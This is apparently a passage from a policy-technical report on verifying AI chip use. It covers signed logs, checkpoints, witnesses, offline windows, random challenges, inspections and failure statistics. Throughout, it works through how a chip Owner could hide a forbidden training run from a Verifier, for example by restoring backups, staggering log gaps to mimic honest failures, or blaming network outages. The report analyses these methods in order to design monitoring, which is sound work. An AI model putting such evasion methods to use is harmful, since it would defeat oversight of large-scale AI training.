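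A log run by the company Venafi was effectively rolled back on 28 February 2017. An outage at Amazon stopped the log's backups at 17:38 GMT, but the log kept growing, and at 18:42 it signed a head for 90,167 entries. The server shut down at 18:55. When the log came back at 22:22, it loaded the last good backup, from 17:36, and signed a head for 90,161 entries. The new head didn't fit the earlier history. Venafi noticed within minutes and stopped the server, but nine monitors had already received the bad head.

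Ayer (2017), who runs a monitor, published the evidence the same day in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*. (An STH, or signed tree head, is a signed log head.) The log could not supply a valid consistency proof between the bad head and a later one, and the certificate at one position differed from the one he had recorded there. Two weeks later, Sleevi (2017) announced in *Upcoming Log Removal* that Chrome would stop accepting the log, even though the inconsistency was accidental.

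In the other case, engineers at TrustAsia, a certificate authority, had cloned their live system to build a test system, and a wrong address connected a test machine to the live system. On 4 November 2020, the Trust Asia 2021 log signed a head for 228,935 entries when it already had more than 454,000. Its head had been different when it reached 228,935 entries two weeks earlier. Ayer (2020) reported this the same day in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*. TrustAsia traced the faulty machine the next day, and Chrome retired the affected logs.

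Detection was fast in both cases because the bad heads were public and the monitors had kept records. An attacker would have shown the bad head only to a victim who kept no records, so these cases are little evidence of how quickly anyone would find a deliberate split view. For chips, they suggest that a Verifier with good records would catch an accidental rollback or clone at the next report. If an Owner deliberately gave two Verifiers separate histories, only comparison between the Verifiers would reveal it.

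Two conflicting heads are evidence of a fork only if just one log uses the signing key. In 2016, the certificate authority Izenpe was running a test log and a live log with the same key (*Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, 2016). If a chip vendor copied a broken chip's key into its replacement, the two chips' logs would look like a fork even if both were honest.

### When the Verifier is at fault

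The Verifier might lose a report, alter it, or deny that it ever arrived. Altering a report is the hardest of these, because any change invalidates the chip's signature. For the same reason, a Verifier can't fake a fork to frame an Owner unless it can make the chip's key sign a false head. A vendor might do this by approving malicious firmware, or by secretly keeping a copy of the key when the chip is made. If reports also need countersignatures from five of seven witnesses, the vendor would have to get five witnesses to sign the false head.

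Signed receipts let the Owner answer most denials. If the regulator accuses the Owner of sending nothing on Tuesday, the Owner can produce Tuesday's receipt, which has the regulator's signature on that day's log head. If the regulator has restored its server from Monday's backup, it can also use the receipt to identify the head missing from its records.

But an Owner with something to hide would not mention the lost record. If the regulator has lost A160 and gives A100 as the latest head, the Owner can restore the log to entry 100 and erase an hour of logged work that the regulator had already acknowledged. A corrupt official could even delete A160 on purpose, as a favour to the Owner. Receipts don't help here, because only the Owner has one and the Owner benefits from the loss. With gossip, a vendor who also received A160 can show that the regulator's record is out of date.

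Treitz and Künnemann found a similar gap in Certificate Transparency. Outsiders can't tell whether a monitor ignored a rogue certificate or never received it. They added signed receipts to their model of Chrome's auditing, and browsers could require a receipt before continuing. The receipts made it possible to assign blame correctly in the model, even when certificate authorities, logs and monitors all misbehaved. They present this as a proof of concept, not a finished proposal.

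A Verifier can also receive a report and refuse to send the receipt. The Owner then has no proof of delivery, and if the chip's allowance depends on the receipt, the Verifier can shut the chip down by withholding it. Sending the same report to witnesses gives the Owner some protection. If five witnesses countersign the report on Tuesday, their signatures show that the chip had produced it by then and that the Owner was not hiding it. The signatures don't prove that the Verifier received the report, but they make it much harder to sustain an accusation that the Owner withheld it.

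### Witnesses for rival states

Suppose two rival states each nominate three witnesses, a neutral country nominates a seventh, and every report needs five countersignatures. Although the rivals have equal numbers, three misbehaving witnesses are just enough to pass a fork. One state's three witnesses could countersign both branches for a company in their own country. The Owner would then show each branch to a different two of the remaining four witnesses, and both branches would have five signatures. The same three witnesses could also block every report from the rival's chips.

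A safer rule is to require signatures from at least two of each state's three witnesses. To get two branches signed, a state would then need four signatures from its rival's three witnesses, so at least one of them would have to betray its own side by signing both. The protocol from Meiklejohn and colleagues allows this rule because each recipient can decide whose signatures it requires. But either state could still block reports by having two of its witnesses refuse to sign. Governments might tolerate this if it only delayed paperwork, but they would be much less likely to if missing signatures stopped their chips from running.

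The states' own Verifiers are obvious candidates for witnesses, since they already have the equipment to check reports. Meiklejohn and colleagues similarly suggest that the operators of certificate logs could act as witnesses for one another. A treaty secretariat, a neutral country's standards agency or a university could fill the remaining places. Chip vendors have the technical skill, but they sell to the Owners and answer to their home governments. Witnesses that the same government can give orders to should count as one in any estimate of how many might misbehave together.

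Witnesses would also learn each chip's entry count and reporting times, which a state may not want its rival to know. Padding the log would hide only part of this information.

It would help if the Owner didn't know which witness was asking, because the Owner could otherwise load whichever branch of the chip's log that witness had seen before. Niels suggested that a log operator should have to commit to a head before learning the witness's identity, which makes a split view harder to maintain. The witnesses could send their requests through a shared relay, but the requests would have to leave out the last accepted entry count, since that number could identify the witness. The chip would sign its newest head first and supply the consistency proof afterwards.

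Gossip cannot reveal a branch that nobody received. If the Owner erases work before the next checkpoint, the vendor and the regulator both receive the same later head and find that their records agree. All seven witnesses would countersign it without misbehaving, because it extends the last head they saw.

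## How long a chip may run offline

Start-up checks and random challenges both need a working connection. Connections sometimes fail, so a designer has to decide how long a chip may keep computing when it can't reach the Verifier. With a one-hour limit, a broken cable would interrupt legitimate work, but a month would give a large Owner enough time to train a whole model unseen.

### Interval, window and delay

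The checkpoint interval is the normal time between reports, say one hour. The offline window is the longest time a chip may run without an acknowledged checkpoint, say 24 hours. The detection delay is the time from an evasion until the Verifier has evidence of it, and it can be much longer than either.

Suppose a receipt arrives at noon on Monday. The Owner copies the storage, disconnects the site and starts a hidden job. The 1 p.m. report never arrives, but a broken cable would have the same effect. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, an hour before the chips would stop, the Owner restores the copy and reconnects. The next report correctly extends the acknowledged head, but the log has no entries for the last 23 hours. If the Verifier then needs a week to rule out a power failure, it has its evidence about eight days after the job began. In the worst case:

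Detection delay = offline window + delivery time + investigation time

Delivering a report takes a fraction of a second over a network but can take days by courier. The formula omits the interval between reports because this Owner was willing to miss reports. An Owner who never misses one can hide at most an hour's work at a time.

### Why chips need to run offline at all

The most obvious reason to let chips run offline is that networks fail. If a training run uses every chip in a building, a network outage longer than the allowed offline period stops the whole run.

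Some sites have no outside connection because their Owners are protecting military work or valuable model weights. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that the Owner of such a site could collect the chips' identity numbers and request licences by email or through a web portal. Someone would then carry the licences into the site.

The Verifier's servers can fail too. If they were down for longer than the window, every chip that reports to the Verifier would stop, and all of them would need receipts at once when it recovered. At the 3,000 writes a second that Nimble reached, issuing receipts to ten million chips would take nearly an hour. A longer window makes such a stoppage less likely and gives an Owner time to protest if the Verifier withholds receipts unfairly.

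But governments may want to stop chips quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents expiring licences as a "pause button" that an international body could use to halt large-scale AI development by refusing renewals. Each chip would stop only when its current licence ran out, so with a 30-day window, some could keep running for up to 30 days after the decision.

### How much computing fits in one window

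The most an Owner can hide in a single window is:

Hidden computing ≤ number of chips × useful speed × offline window

A chip's useful speed is its peak speed multiplied by its utilization. A chip with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and a utilization of 40% does 10^15 useful operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 chips together do 10^20 useful operations per second.

| Offline window | Most that 100,000 chips can hide |
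|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| 1 week | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The EU AI Act's extra duties start at 10^25 operations. A one-day window keeps this Owner just below that threshold, while a one-week window allows six times the threshold. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, because the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months. A 30-day window would allow this Owner more than twice even that higher number.

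A Verifier can also start from the threshold and work out the window. The result depends on how many chips the Owner has:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

A single offline window for all Owners would be either needlessly strict for small Owners or useless against large ones. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months, but an Owner with enough chips could do the same amount of work within a window of a few days. For example, 100,000 chips running for four and a half days do as much work as 5,000 chips running for 90 days.

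The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes that every chip works on the hidden job and that the work divides perfectly between them, as Shavit also assumes to be conservative. A real run would lose some computing time to communication between chips. However, many chips calculate faster at lower precision, so the Verifier has to use the chip's speed at the fastest precision that is good enough for training.

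### Using the window again and again

The Owner can use the offline window again after each receipt, so a short window doesn't limit the total computing it can hide. Twelve one-day windows add up to 10^26 operations. Over a year, an Owner who was offline half the time could hide half a year of computing, whether each window lasted an hour or a month.

Shorter windows do make the pattern easier to see, because each use of a window leaves a gap in the log. The Verifier could therefore cap the total missing time per year as well as setting a window. For 100,000 chips and a threshold of 10^25, the cap would be 2.8 million chip-hours, or 28 hours of the whole site's time. The Owner would have to account for 99.7% of the chips' time with acknowledged log entries or proof that the chips were off. This cap would give a numerical limit for the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe.

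Owners could also split a training run between them. Suppose ten sites with 100,000 chips each have one 24-hour outage a year, and each site passes the weights to the next. Together they would do 8.6 × 10^25 operations, with only one outage on each site's record. Shavit considers a similar problem, in which a government makes several firms each contribute a few chips, and proposes that an international Verifier monitor all of them as if they were one Owner. For offline time, this would mean that all the sites that might be cooperating share a single budget, which honest firms would probably resent.

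### The odds of avoiding a random challenge

With random challenges, the Verifier can catch evasions much shorter than the window. Suppose the Verifier sends challenges independently at an average rate of λ per day. If we divide an evasion of *d* days into *n* short slices, each slice has a chance of about λ*d*/*n* of containing a challenge, so the chance that none does is about (1 − λ*d*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*d*).

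| Length of evasion | Escapes at one challenge a day | Escapes at six a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 78% |
| 8 hours | 72% | 14% |
| 1 day | 37% | 0.25% |
| 3 days | 5% | Less than 0.0001% |

Because the challenges are independent, the Owner learns nothing about the next one from the last. If the Verifier instead sent exactly one challenge per calendar day at a random time, an Owner who received it at 1 a.m. would know that the next 23 hours were free of challenges. Splitting up the work doesn't help the Owner either, because 72 separate hours of evasion have the same 5% chance of escaping as three days in a row.

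To hide a large run, the Owner also has to avoid challenges to many chips. If challenges to *N* chips are independent, the chance that no chip is challenged is e^(−*N*λ*d*). For a given challenge rate, the exponent depends only on the total number of chip-days. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 116,000 chip-days. At one challenge per chip per day, the Owner would have to explain about 116,000 missing or incriminating answers. Challenging each chip about once every 106 years would give a 95% chance of at least one challenge during the run.

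The Owner can undo this by reporting a single outage. If it says the site's connection failed for 28 hours, that one failure would explain every unanswered challenge in that time. Although the Verifier chose the challenge times independently, the answers all depended on the same connection. The Verifier therefore has one suspicious event to judge instead of 116,000, and how suspicious it is depends on how often honest sites lose their connections.

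Complete logs make it harder to hide a rollback behind a claimed network failure. If only the network failed, the chips kept running and wrote an entry every minute, so an honest Owner can hand over the full record when the link returns. An Owner who ran a hidden job and then restored an old copy will have a gap in the record, and must claim that the power failed too. A power meter or the electricity company's records could show whether it did. A second network connection from another company would also help, because the Owner would then have to explain why both connections failed at once.

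### Rolling back the deadline

All these figures assume that the chip stops when its window ends. But a seven-day countdown has the same weakness as the 60-minute firmware limit. If the chip keeps the countdown in the Owner's storage, the Owner can restore Monday's copy every Sunday and run the chip for a year on one receipt.

Putting an expiry date on the receipt doesn't solve this, because the chip needs the current date to check it. Without a battery, the chip's clock stops when the power goes off, and after a restart it would have to get the time from the Owner's computer, which the Owner can set to an earlier date.

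The remedy is again to require the chip to contact the Verifier at every start. The chip can't compute until the Verifier replies to its start-up request. The reply starts a seven-day countdown in working memory, and each later receipt resets it. Cutting the power erases the countdown, so a disconnected chip can compute only until the countdown ends or the chip restarts.

The drawback is that the window covers only network failures. If a storm cut both the power and the network, the chips would sit idle until the network returned, even if the power came back within a minute.

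Some designs measure the window in work instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences that expire after a set number of operations or memory transfers. The example licence in *Near-Term Enforcement* grants 10^15 clock cycles, which would last a little under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The chip can enforce this limit with a counter, without tracking the date. But an Owner could save up unused licences, and ten of them would let the chip run for about two months without contact. *Near-Term Enforcement* proposes that the regulator require signed proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

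*Near-Term Enforcement* also considers recording used licences in spare fuses on the chip, which would prevent reuse without requiring the chip to make contact at every start. By the paper's guess, a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 bits, one per licence, a chip that had to last five years could use a new licence only every 18 days. In that time, 100,000 chips could do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the shortage of secure memory makes the window far too long for a large site.

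### Sites with no network connection

A courier can carry checkpoints from an isolated site on a storage drive and bring back the receipts. Suppose the courier leaves every Monday, reaches the Verifier on Tuesday, and returns on Thursday with the signed receipts. If a flight is cancelled, the chips have to last until the following week's trip is complete. Counting from the moment a chip signed its last acknowledged checkpoint, the window must be:

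2 weekly intervals + 3 days for the round trip = 17 days

An Owner with 100,000 chips could hide 1.5 × 10^26 operations in that time. Keeping a single window below 10^25 operations would limit the site to about 6,800 chips.

The chip also has to count from when it signed the checkpoint, not from when the receipt came back. Counting from the receipt would give the Owner three extra days here, although the difference is negligible on a network.

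The courier also brings the Verifier's random numbers, which makes reports harder to date. Suppose a number reaches the site on Thursday. The Owner could have the chip sign a checkpoint immediately, run a hidden job until Monday, and then hand over Thursday's checkpoint. The log would be four days short, but the Owner could say the chip had signed early. To prevent this, the courier could carry a small trusted device that issues the number on the spot and gives the chip only a few seconds to answer.

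Restarts are a bigger problem. A chip that loses power just after Monday's courier has left can't send its request until the next Monday or get a reply until that Thursday, so a one-second power cut could stop it from computing for ten days.

The Verifier could avoid most of this by keeping a sealed machine of its own inside the site. The machine would collect the chips' checkpoints every hour, issue receipts and answer start-up requests without an outside connection. It could use an older type of processor with built-in flash memory to retain the checkpoints it received. An inspector would collect its records once a week. The chips' window could then be a few hours, although the Verifier might still not learn of an evasion for a week. This arrangement would depend on the seal, because the machine would be in the Owner's building.

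A site could also use a one-way link, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If it points outward, the site can send a checkpoint every hour and nobody can use the link to break in. The Verifier gets its evidence within the hour, but it can't send back random numbers or receipts, so a courier still has to bring those. The Owner could also hold back signed reports and send them later, while the chip was doing something else. But to build up 12 hours of such reports, the Owner would have to fall 12 hours behind, and the Verifier would notice the delay.

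Owners who are guarding secrets also worry about an outward link. At 200 bytes an hour each, 100,000 chips send 480 megabytes a day, which is more than enough traffic for an insider to smuggle secrets out.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

Inspectors can also visit a site and read the chips' records directly. Shavit worked out how many chips they need to inspect. The Verifier wants to find at least one chip that saved a hash of the model's weights during the forbidden run. In each monitoring period it has to inspect *s* chips, where:

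s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, *H* is the number of operations in it, *a* is the number of operations one chip does in a day, and *C* is the number of chips the Owner has. The run lasts *T* days, each monitoring period lasts *Tₘ* days, and each chip saves an average of *f* hashes a day.

The row of Shavit's table closest to the EU threshold is for a projected model with 280 billion parameters. It assumes H100 chips at full speed, one hash every ten days on average, monthly monitoring and a 90% chance of detection:

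| Operations | H100s needed to train it in a year | Inspections a year if the Owner has 1,000 chips | If 100,000 | If 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |

The middle figure is easy to check. If 314 of 100,000 chips take part, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of them. A participating chip has a 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, chance of having saved at least one hash in 30 days, by the same calculation as for three days of daily challenges. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.298% chance of success, and 771 inspections, or about 63 chips a month, give a 90% chance of at least one success.

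Hashes from the first *H* operations aren't evidence of a violation, because the Owner could have stopped there without breaking the rules. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least 2*H* operations.

The method suits isolated sites because it needs no network, but it requires records that the Owner can't reset. If a chip keeps its hashes in the Owner's storage, the Owner can restore an old copy before the inspector arrives. The inspector would find an intact chip, approved firmware and a valid log without the incriminating hash. Inspecting more chips wouldn't help, since every chip in the run could look the same. Only hashes covered by an earlier checkpoint would be safe.

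For chips with secure records, the staffing looks manageable. Shavit estimated that covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year for a run of this size. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 in 2021.

### The nuclear inspectors' deadlines

The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its deadlines depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives these conversion times and detection goals:

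| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For AI chips, the conversion time would be the time needed to finish a forbidden run. That is 28 hours with 100,000 chips and 116 days with 1,000. The offline window could depend on the size of the site, as the IAEA's goals depend on the material. The nuclear goals are loose enough that a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the next one was due.

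The agency also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb in a short time, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. Frequent checks are meant to catch the first, and a full accounting over a longer period the second. Similarly, the window would be meant to catch a single long stretch of missing time, and the yearly budget for missing time would be meant to catch short stretches that add up.

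Detection goals are planning targets, and the IAEA relies on states to let its inspectors in. Its 2022 glossary still lists obstructing inspectors among the ways a state might conceal a diversion. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost the access they needed to verify the country's stock of near weapons-grade uranium. They still couldn't verify it in November 2026, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026). By then the gap had lasted 17 months, and the detection goal for such material is one month.

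Iran said that threats of further attack made talks on monitoring impossible, so the IAEA has a stated cause for the outage but cannot check what happened during it. In September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such report in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). A chip with a working countdown would have stopped by itself long before any board could meet.

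### Austria's cash registers

Austria has a much gentler rule for a similar problem, shopkeepers deleting sales from cash registers to pay less tax. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Cash Register Security Regulation* (2015) requires a register to sign every sale. Each signature covers the sale's number, date and amount, an encrypted running total, and the previous sale's signature, so the log forms a chain. The signatures became compulsory in April 2017, according to the ministry's *Cash Register and Receipt Issuing Obligation*.

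The tax authority routinely gets something like a checkpoint from the register only once a year. At the end of each month, the register signs a receipt for zero euros, which records the running total in the register's own log. Of these receipts, only the one at the end of the year has to be validated on FinanzOnline, the authority's website, as fiskaltrust's *Cash Register Integration* explains. The shop also makes a backup every quarter, but keeps it itself.

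This can work because customers hold the evidence in the meantime. Each receipt carries its signature in a code that an inspector can scan. If a shopkeeper restored Monday's log on Wednesday, Tuesday's customers would still have signed receipts for sales missing from the log. An inspector can also demand a receipt for zero euros on the spot, which works much like a random challenge. A forbidden training run leaves no receipts with outsiders, so AI chips need to report far more often.

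The rules let a shop keep selling if its signing device fails and no other register is available, but every receipt must state that the device has failed. When the device works again, it signs a receipt covering the unsigned sales. If the whole register fails, the staff write receipts by hand, keep copies and enter the sales later. A register that needs a new log continues the chain from the last signature still available.

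The regulation requires the shop to report any failure that is more than temporary "without unnecessary delay". The *Glossary on fiscalization in Austria* from orderbird, which supplies register software, says that shops have to report an outage of more than 48 hours within a week. The rules set no maximum length for an outage, presumably because closing a café over a faulty signing device would cost more than the tax at stake.

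When its offline window ends, a chip could also slow down instead of shutting down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests this option for chips with expired licences. At a tenth of their normal speed, 100,000 chips could still answer some users' questions during a long outage, but they would need 11.6 days instead of 28 hours to perform 10^25 operations.

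## Telling evasion from accident

Austria's tax rules allow for cash registers that break down. AI chips break down too, so honest data centres will sometimes miss reports, lose log entries or even sign heads that contradict each other. The Verifier has to judge how likely it is that an irregularity came from cheating.

### What a fork, a gap and a silence prove

A fork is the strongest evidence because anyone with the chip's public key can verify the two contradictory messages. It proves that the chip returned to an earlier state or that someone else has its key.

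A gap means that the log has too few entries for the time that has passed. It shows at most that the chip was off or that its entries are gone. Silence, when no report arrives, is the weakest evidence, because the fault could be anywhere between the chip and the Verifier's own server.

All of them have innocent causes:

| Innocent cause | Silence | Gap | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network outage | Yes | No, if the chip kept logging | No |
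| Power loss before a write | Until the chip restarts | Yes | Only if the chip had already reported the lost entries |
| Restored backup | During the repair | Yes | If the backup is older than the acknowledged head |
| Replaced board that held the log | During the repair | Yes | If the chip starts a new log with its old key |
| Firmware fault | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A fork is much weaker evidence of intent. A careful cheat, like Shavit's covert adversary, would restore a copy made at the acknowledged head, which leaves a gap but no fork. A fork therefore suggests either a careless cheat or an accident.

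In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures of public Certificate Transparency logs between 2016 and 2025, four of which were forks, meaning that a log had inconsistent heads. He traced only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise. That one was presumably the leak of a private key rather than a fork, so all four forks were probably accidents. But an Owner with a forbidden training run to hide has more reason to cheat than the operator of a certificate log, so a smaller share of forks might be innocent on AI chips.

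An accident can also leave an entry that doesn't match its own log. In 2021 a single bit flipped in a log called Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Andrew, a contributor to the Certificate Transparency mailing list, explained that the damage was in an entry's hash, which was already part of the log's signed tree. The operator could have repaired the log only by finding an entry that produced the damaged hash, which is infeasible.

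A chance error could flip one bit of an honest chip Owner's hash, but comparing it with the correct hash would help to show that the Owner hadn't altered the log. The damaged hash would differ in only one of its 256 bits, while the hash of an altered entry would differ in about half of them.

Spare copies of log entries can also clear an Owner of suspected evasion. Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* incident report traces incorrect timestamps in a certificate log to a database migration in December 2021. Google had copied one of the affected entries into its own mirror before the migration, so the original timestamp survived. A chip Owner could likewise keep copies of its log entries in another building, and the signed heads would show whether those copies were genuine.

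### Why a crash can look like a rollback

Suppose a chip raises a permanent counter before writing each entry to a log on the Owner's disk. The counter and the log are both at 160. The chip raises the counter to 161, but the power fails before it writes the entry. After the restart, the counter reads 161 and the log ends at 160. The chip would find the same two numbers if it had written entry 161 and the Owner had then restored an older copy of the log ending at entry 160. Because the chip can't tell these cases apart from the numbers alone, a power failure can lead to the false accusations that Brandenburger and colleagues warn about.

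Reversing the order creates the opposite problem. If the chip writes entry 161 first and loses power before raising the counter, the counter still reads 160, and the Owner can load the old log without detection. *Chimera* calls this the "inc-store consistency dilemma". Raising the counter in a TPM, a common type of security chip, takes about 97 milliseconds, so a power cut has a real chance of falling between the two steps.

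With remote checkpoints, the acknowledged head replaces the counter, and the chip should save its entries before it reports them. If the power fails between the two steps, the saved log is ahead of the acknowledged head, and the Verifier accepts this. If the chip reported first, a power cut could destroy entries that the Verifier had already acknowledged, and the honest chip would then fork its log.

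Faulty storage can still cause a fork. Computers often hold new data in a temporary cache before writing it to disk, and a crash erases whatever is still in the cache. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a firmware bug at Meta that switched solid-state drives to read-only mode. With such a bug, a chip that didn't check whether its writes had succeeded would keep computing and reporting while the drive held an old log, then return to that log at the next restart. The Verifier would receive the same contradictory messages as after a deliberate rollback.

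The Verifier can limit how much damage and loss it attributes to a crash. In 2017 Blass and Noubir showed that an attacker could alter a log and then crash the machine to make the damage look accidental. Their analysis, which Avizheh and colleagues also use, starts from the largest number of entries that an ordinary crash can lose. If that number is 20 and the damaged log ends at entry 160, the crash may have damaged entries 141 to 160 and lost up to 20 later ones, but it doesn't explain damage to entry 100. If a chip logs one entry a minute and can lose up to five in a crash, lost writes explain a gap of up to five minutes. To explain an hour-long gap, the Owner has to claim that the chip was off.

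Blass and Noubir's first defence, SLiC, encrypts log entries and stores them in scrambled order. An ordinary crash loses the newest entries, but an attacker who can't tell which entries are new will destroy old ones too. SLiC fails if the attacker can compare the file before and after each write, as the Owner of a chip's storage can.

*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) instead makes lost entries recoverable. It stores the log as a table and adds each new entry to several cells, typically five, using XOR, a bitwise operation that cancels itself when repeated. If a crash or an attacker damages some cells, the others are enough to reconstruct every entry. The scheme tolerates up to about √*n* losses among *n* entries, or 1,000 in a million, and the table is only 12% larger than a plain log. This would save many honest Owners from having to explain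 missing entries. It wouldn't undo a rollback, which replaces the whole table with an undamaged older copy.

### How often honest chips fail

Large clusters fail many times a day. The table scales published rates to 100,000 chips:

| Cluster | Reported failures | Failures a day per 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 80 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 61 |
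| Meta's Llama 3 run, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 47 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 29 |

The first and last rows come from Salpekar and colleagues, and the last assumes eight GPUs per server. The other two come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which reports on a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips in 2025 and also cites the Llama 3 figures. Lablup's own rate is based on only 17 events.

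Some of these failures would leave the log intact. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified on the 32,000-GPU cluster, 119 involved maintenance, reboots or operating system kernel faults, which would often restart the machine. Another 36 involved network switches or cables, and 30 involved solid-state drives. The most common cause was faulty GPU memory, with 155 interruptions, and a chip with faulty memory might go on logging until someone removed its server for repair.

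Network failures also cause some silences. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month. If each of 100,000 chips had one such link, about two a day would lose contact.

Suppose, to be cautious, that every failure in the top row takes one server offline and leaves a gap in the logs of its eight chips. The 80 failures a day would then affect 640 chips. If the chips had permanent counters and wrote one log entry a minute, they would spend 97 milliseconds of each minute, or about 1/620 of their time, raising the counter. With 640 power losses a day at random moments, about one chip a day would lose power during that step and falsely appear to have been rolled back.

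Accidental outages also use up the yearly budget for missing time, which was 2.8 million chip-hours for this site. At 640 chip outages a day, the Owner would stay within the budget only if the average outage lasted less than 12 hours. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware fails at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many failures need repair by the vendor. If the average outage lasted three days, the site would use six times its budget without any cheating. The Owner therefore needs a way to prove that a chip under repair was off, such as a signed record from the vendor that received it.

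### What share of the alarms would be real

Nobody has data on how often Owners would cheat, so this example assumes that one site in 100 is hiding a training run of 10^25 operations over a year. The run needs about 116,000 chip-days, or 14,500 server-days. If the Owner erases one day of work at a time, about 40 servers a day will have a gap. Averaged over all 100 sites, that is 0.4 dishonest gaps per site per day, compared with 80 honest ones:

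0.4 / (80 + 0.4) ≈ 0.5%

Only about one alarm in 200 would be real. The answer depends on both assumptions:

| Sites that cheat | Real alarms, with 80 honest gaps a day | Real alarms, with 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.8% | 12% |

Evasion is easier to tell from accident when the Verifier looks at a whole site. The cheating site has 120 gaps a day instead of 80. If failures were independent, a daily count averaging 80 would typically vary by about 9 in either direction, so even one day at 120 would be unusual. Over 30 days, the site would have 3,600 gaps instead of the expected 2,400, and chance would typically account for a difference of only about 50. Real failures come in clusters, which makes the count vary more, but hardly enough to explain 1,200 extra gaps.

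This works only if the Verifier knows the site's honest failure rate. A well-run site with 29 failures a day could add 40 dishonest gaps, and the total of 69 would still be below Meta's estimate of 80. The honest rate can also change. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose engineers cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. An Owner could exaggerate its failures from the first day, so the Verifier should compare each site with others that use the same hardware.

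Timing can help too. Chips that train one model together usually work in step, so 40 servers might disappear and return at the same moments. A broken switch or power supply can have the same effect, but then the affected servers share that equipment, and an inspector can check the wiring. An Owner could choose 40 servers on one power supply, but that supply would have to appear to fail every day for a year.

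Newer training methods weaken this clue. Salpekar and colleagues designed one that lets groups of chips drop out and rejoin while the others continue training. An Owner could use a similar method to stagger the gaps.

Repeated gaps on one machine may well be accidental, because problems tend to recur on the same machines. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, whether for a fault, slow performance or caution. *AIReSim* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, and the BlueLM engineers found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. An Owner who spread hidden work evenly over all the chips, to keep each one's missing time short, would therefore produce an unnaturally even pattern of gaps.

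The Owner could imitate the uneven pattern instead. Three servers out of 63 is about 5%, or some 4,800 chips at this site. Those chips could complete the hidden run with only 24 missing days each. An inspector could test them for the faults the Owner had reported, but some faults are hard to reproduce. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one calculation error that took more than eight hours of stress testing to trace to the faulty GPUs.

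### Recording honest restores

The Verifier could avoid some false alarms by letting Owners restore backups openly. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents REBOUND, a system that allows cloud administrators to return to an earlier version of their software or data, for example when a new release crashes. It records the return as a new step forward. If version 3 is faulty and the administrator wants version 2 back, the process is as follows:

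1. The administrator asks a trusted program, called the reference monitor, to restore version 2.
2. The monitor checks that version 2 is in its append-only records and that nobody has marked it as unfit for use.
3. The monitor creates version 4, with the same content as version 2 and a note of where it came from.
4. It adds the request and the result to an audit log, hashes all its records into one value, and signs that value together with the next number from a permanent counter.

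A dishonest administrator can still order a restore but can't hide it. After a crash, the monitor raises the counter by two instead of one, so an attacker can't use anything prepared for the skipped number. In tests, REBOUND added less than a second to simple software builds and less than 5% to complex ones.

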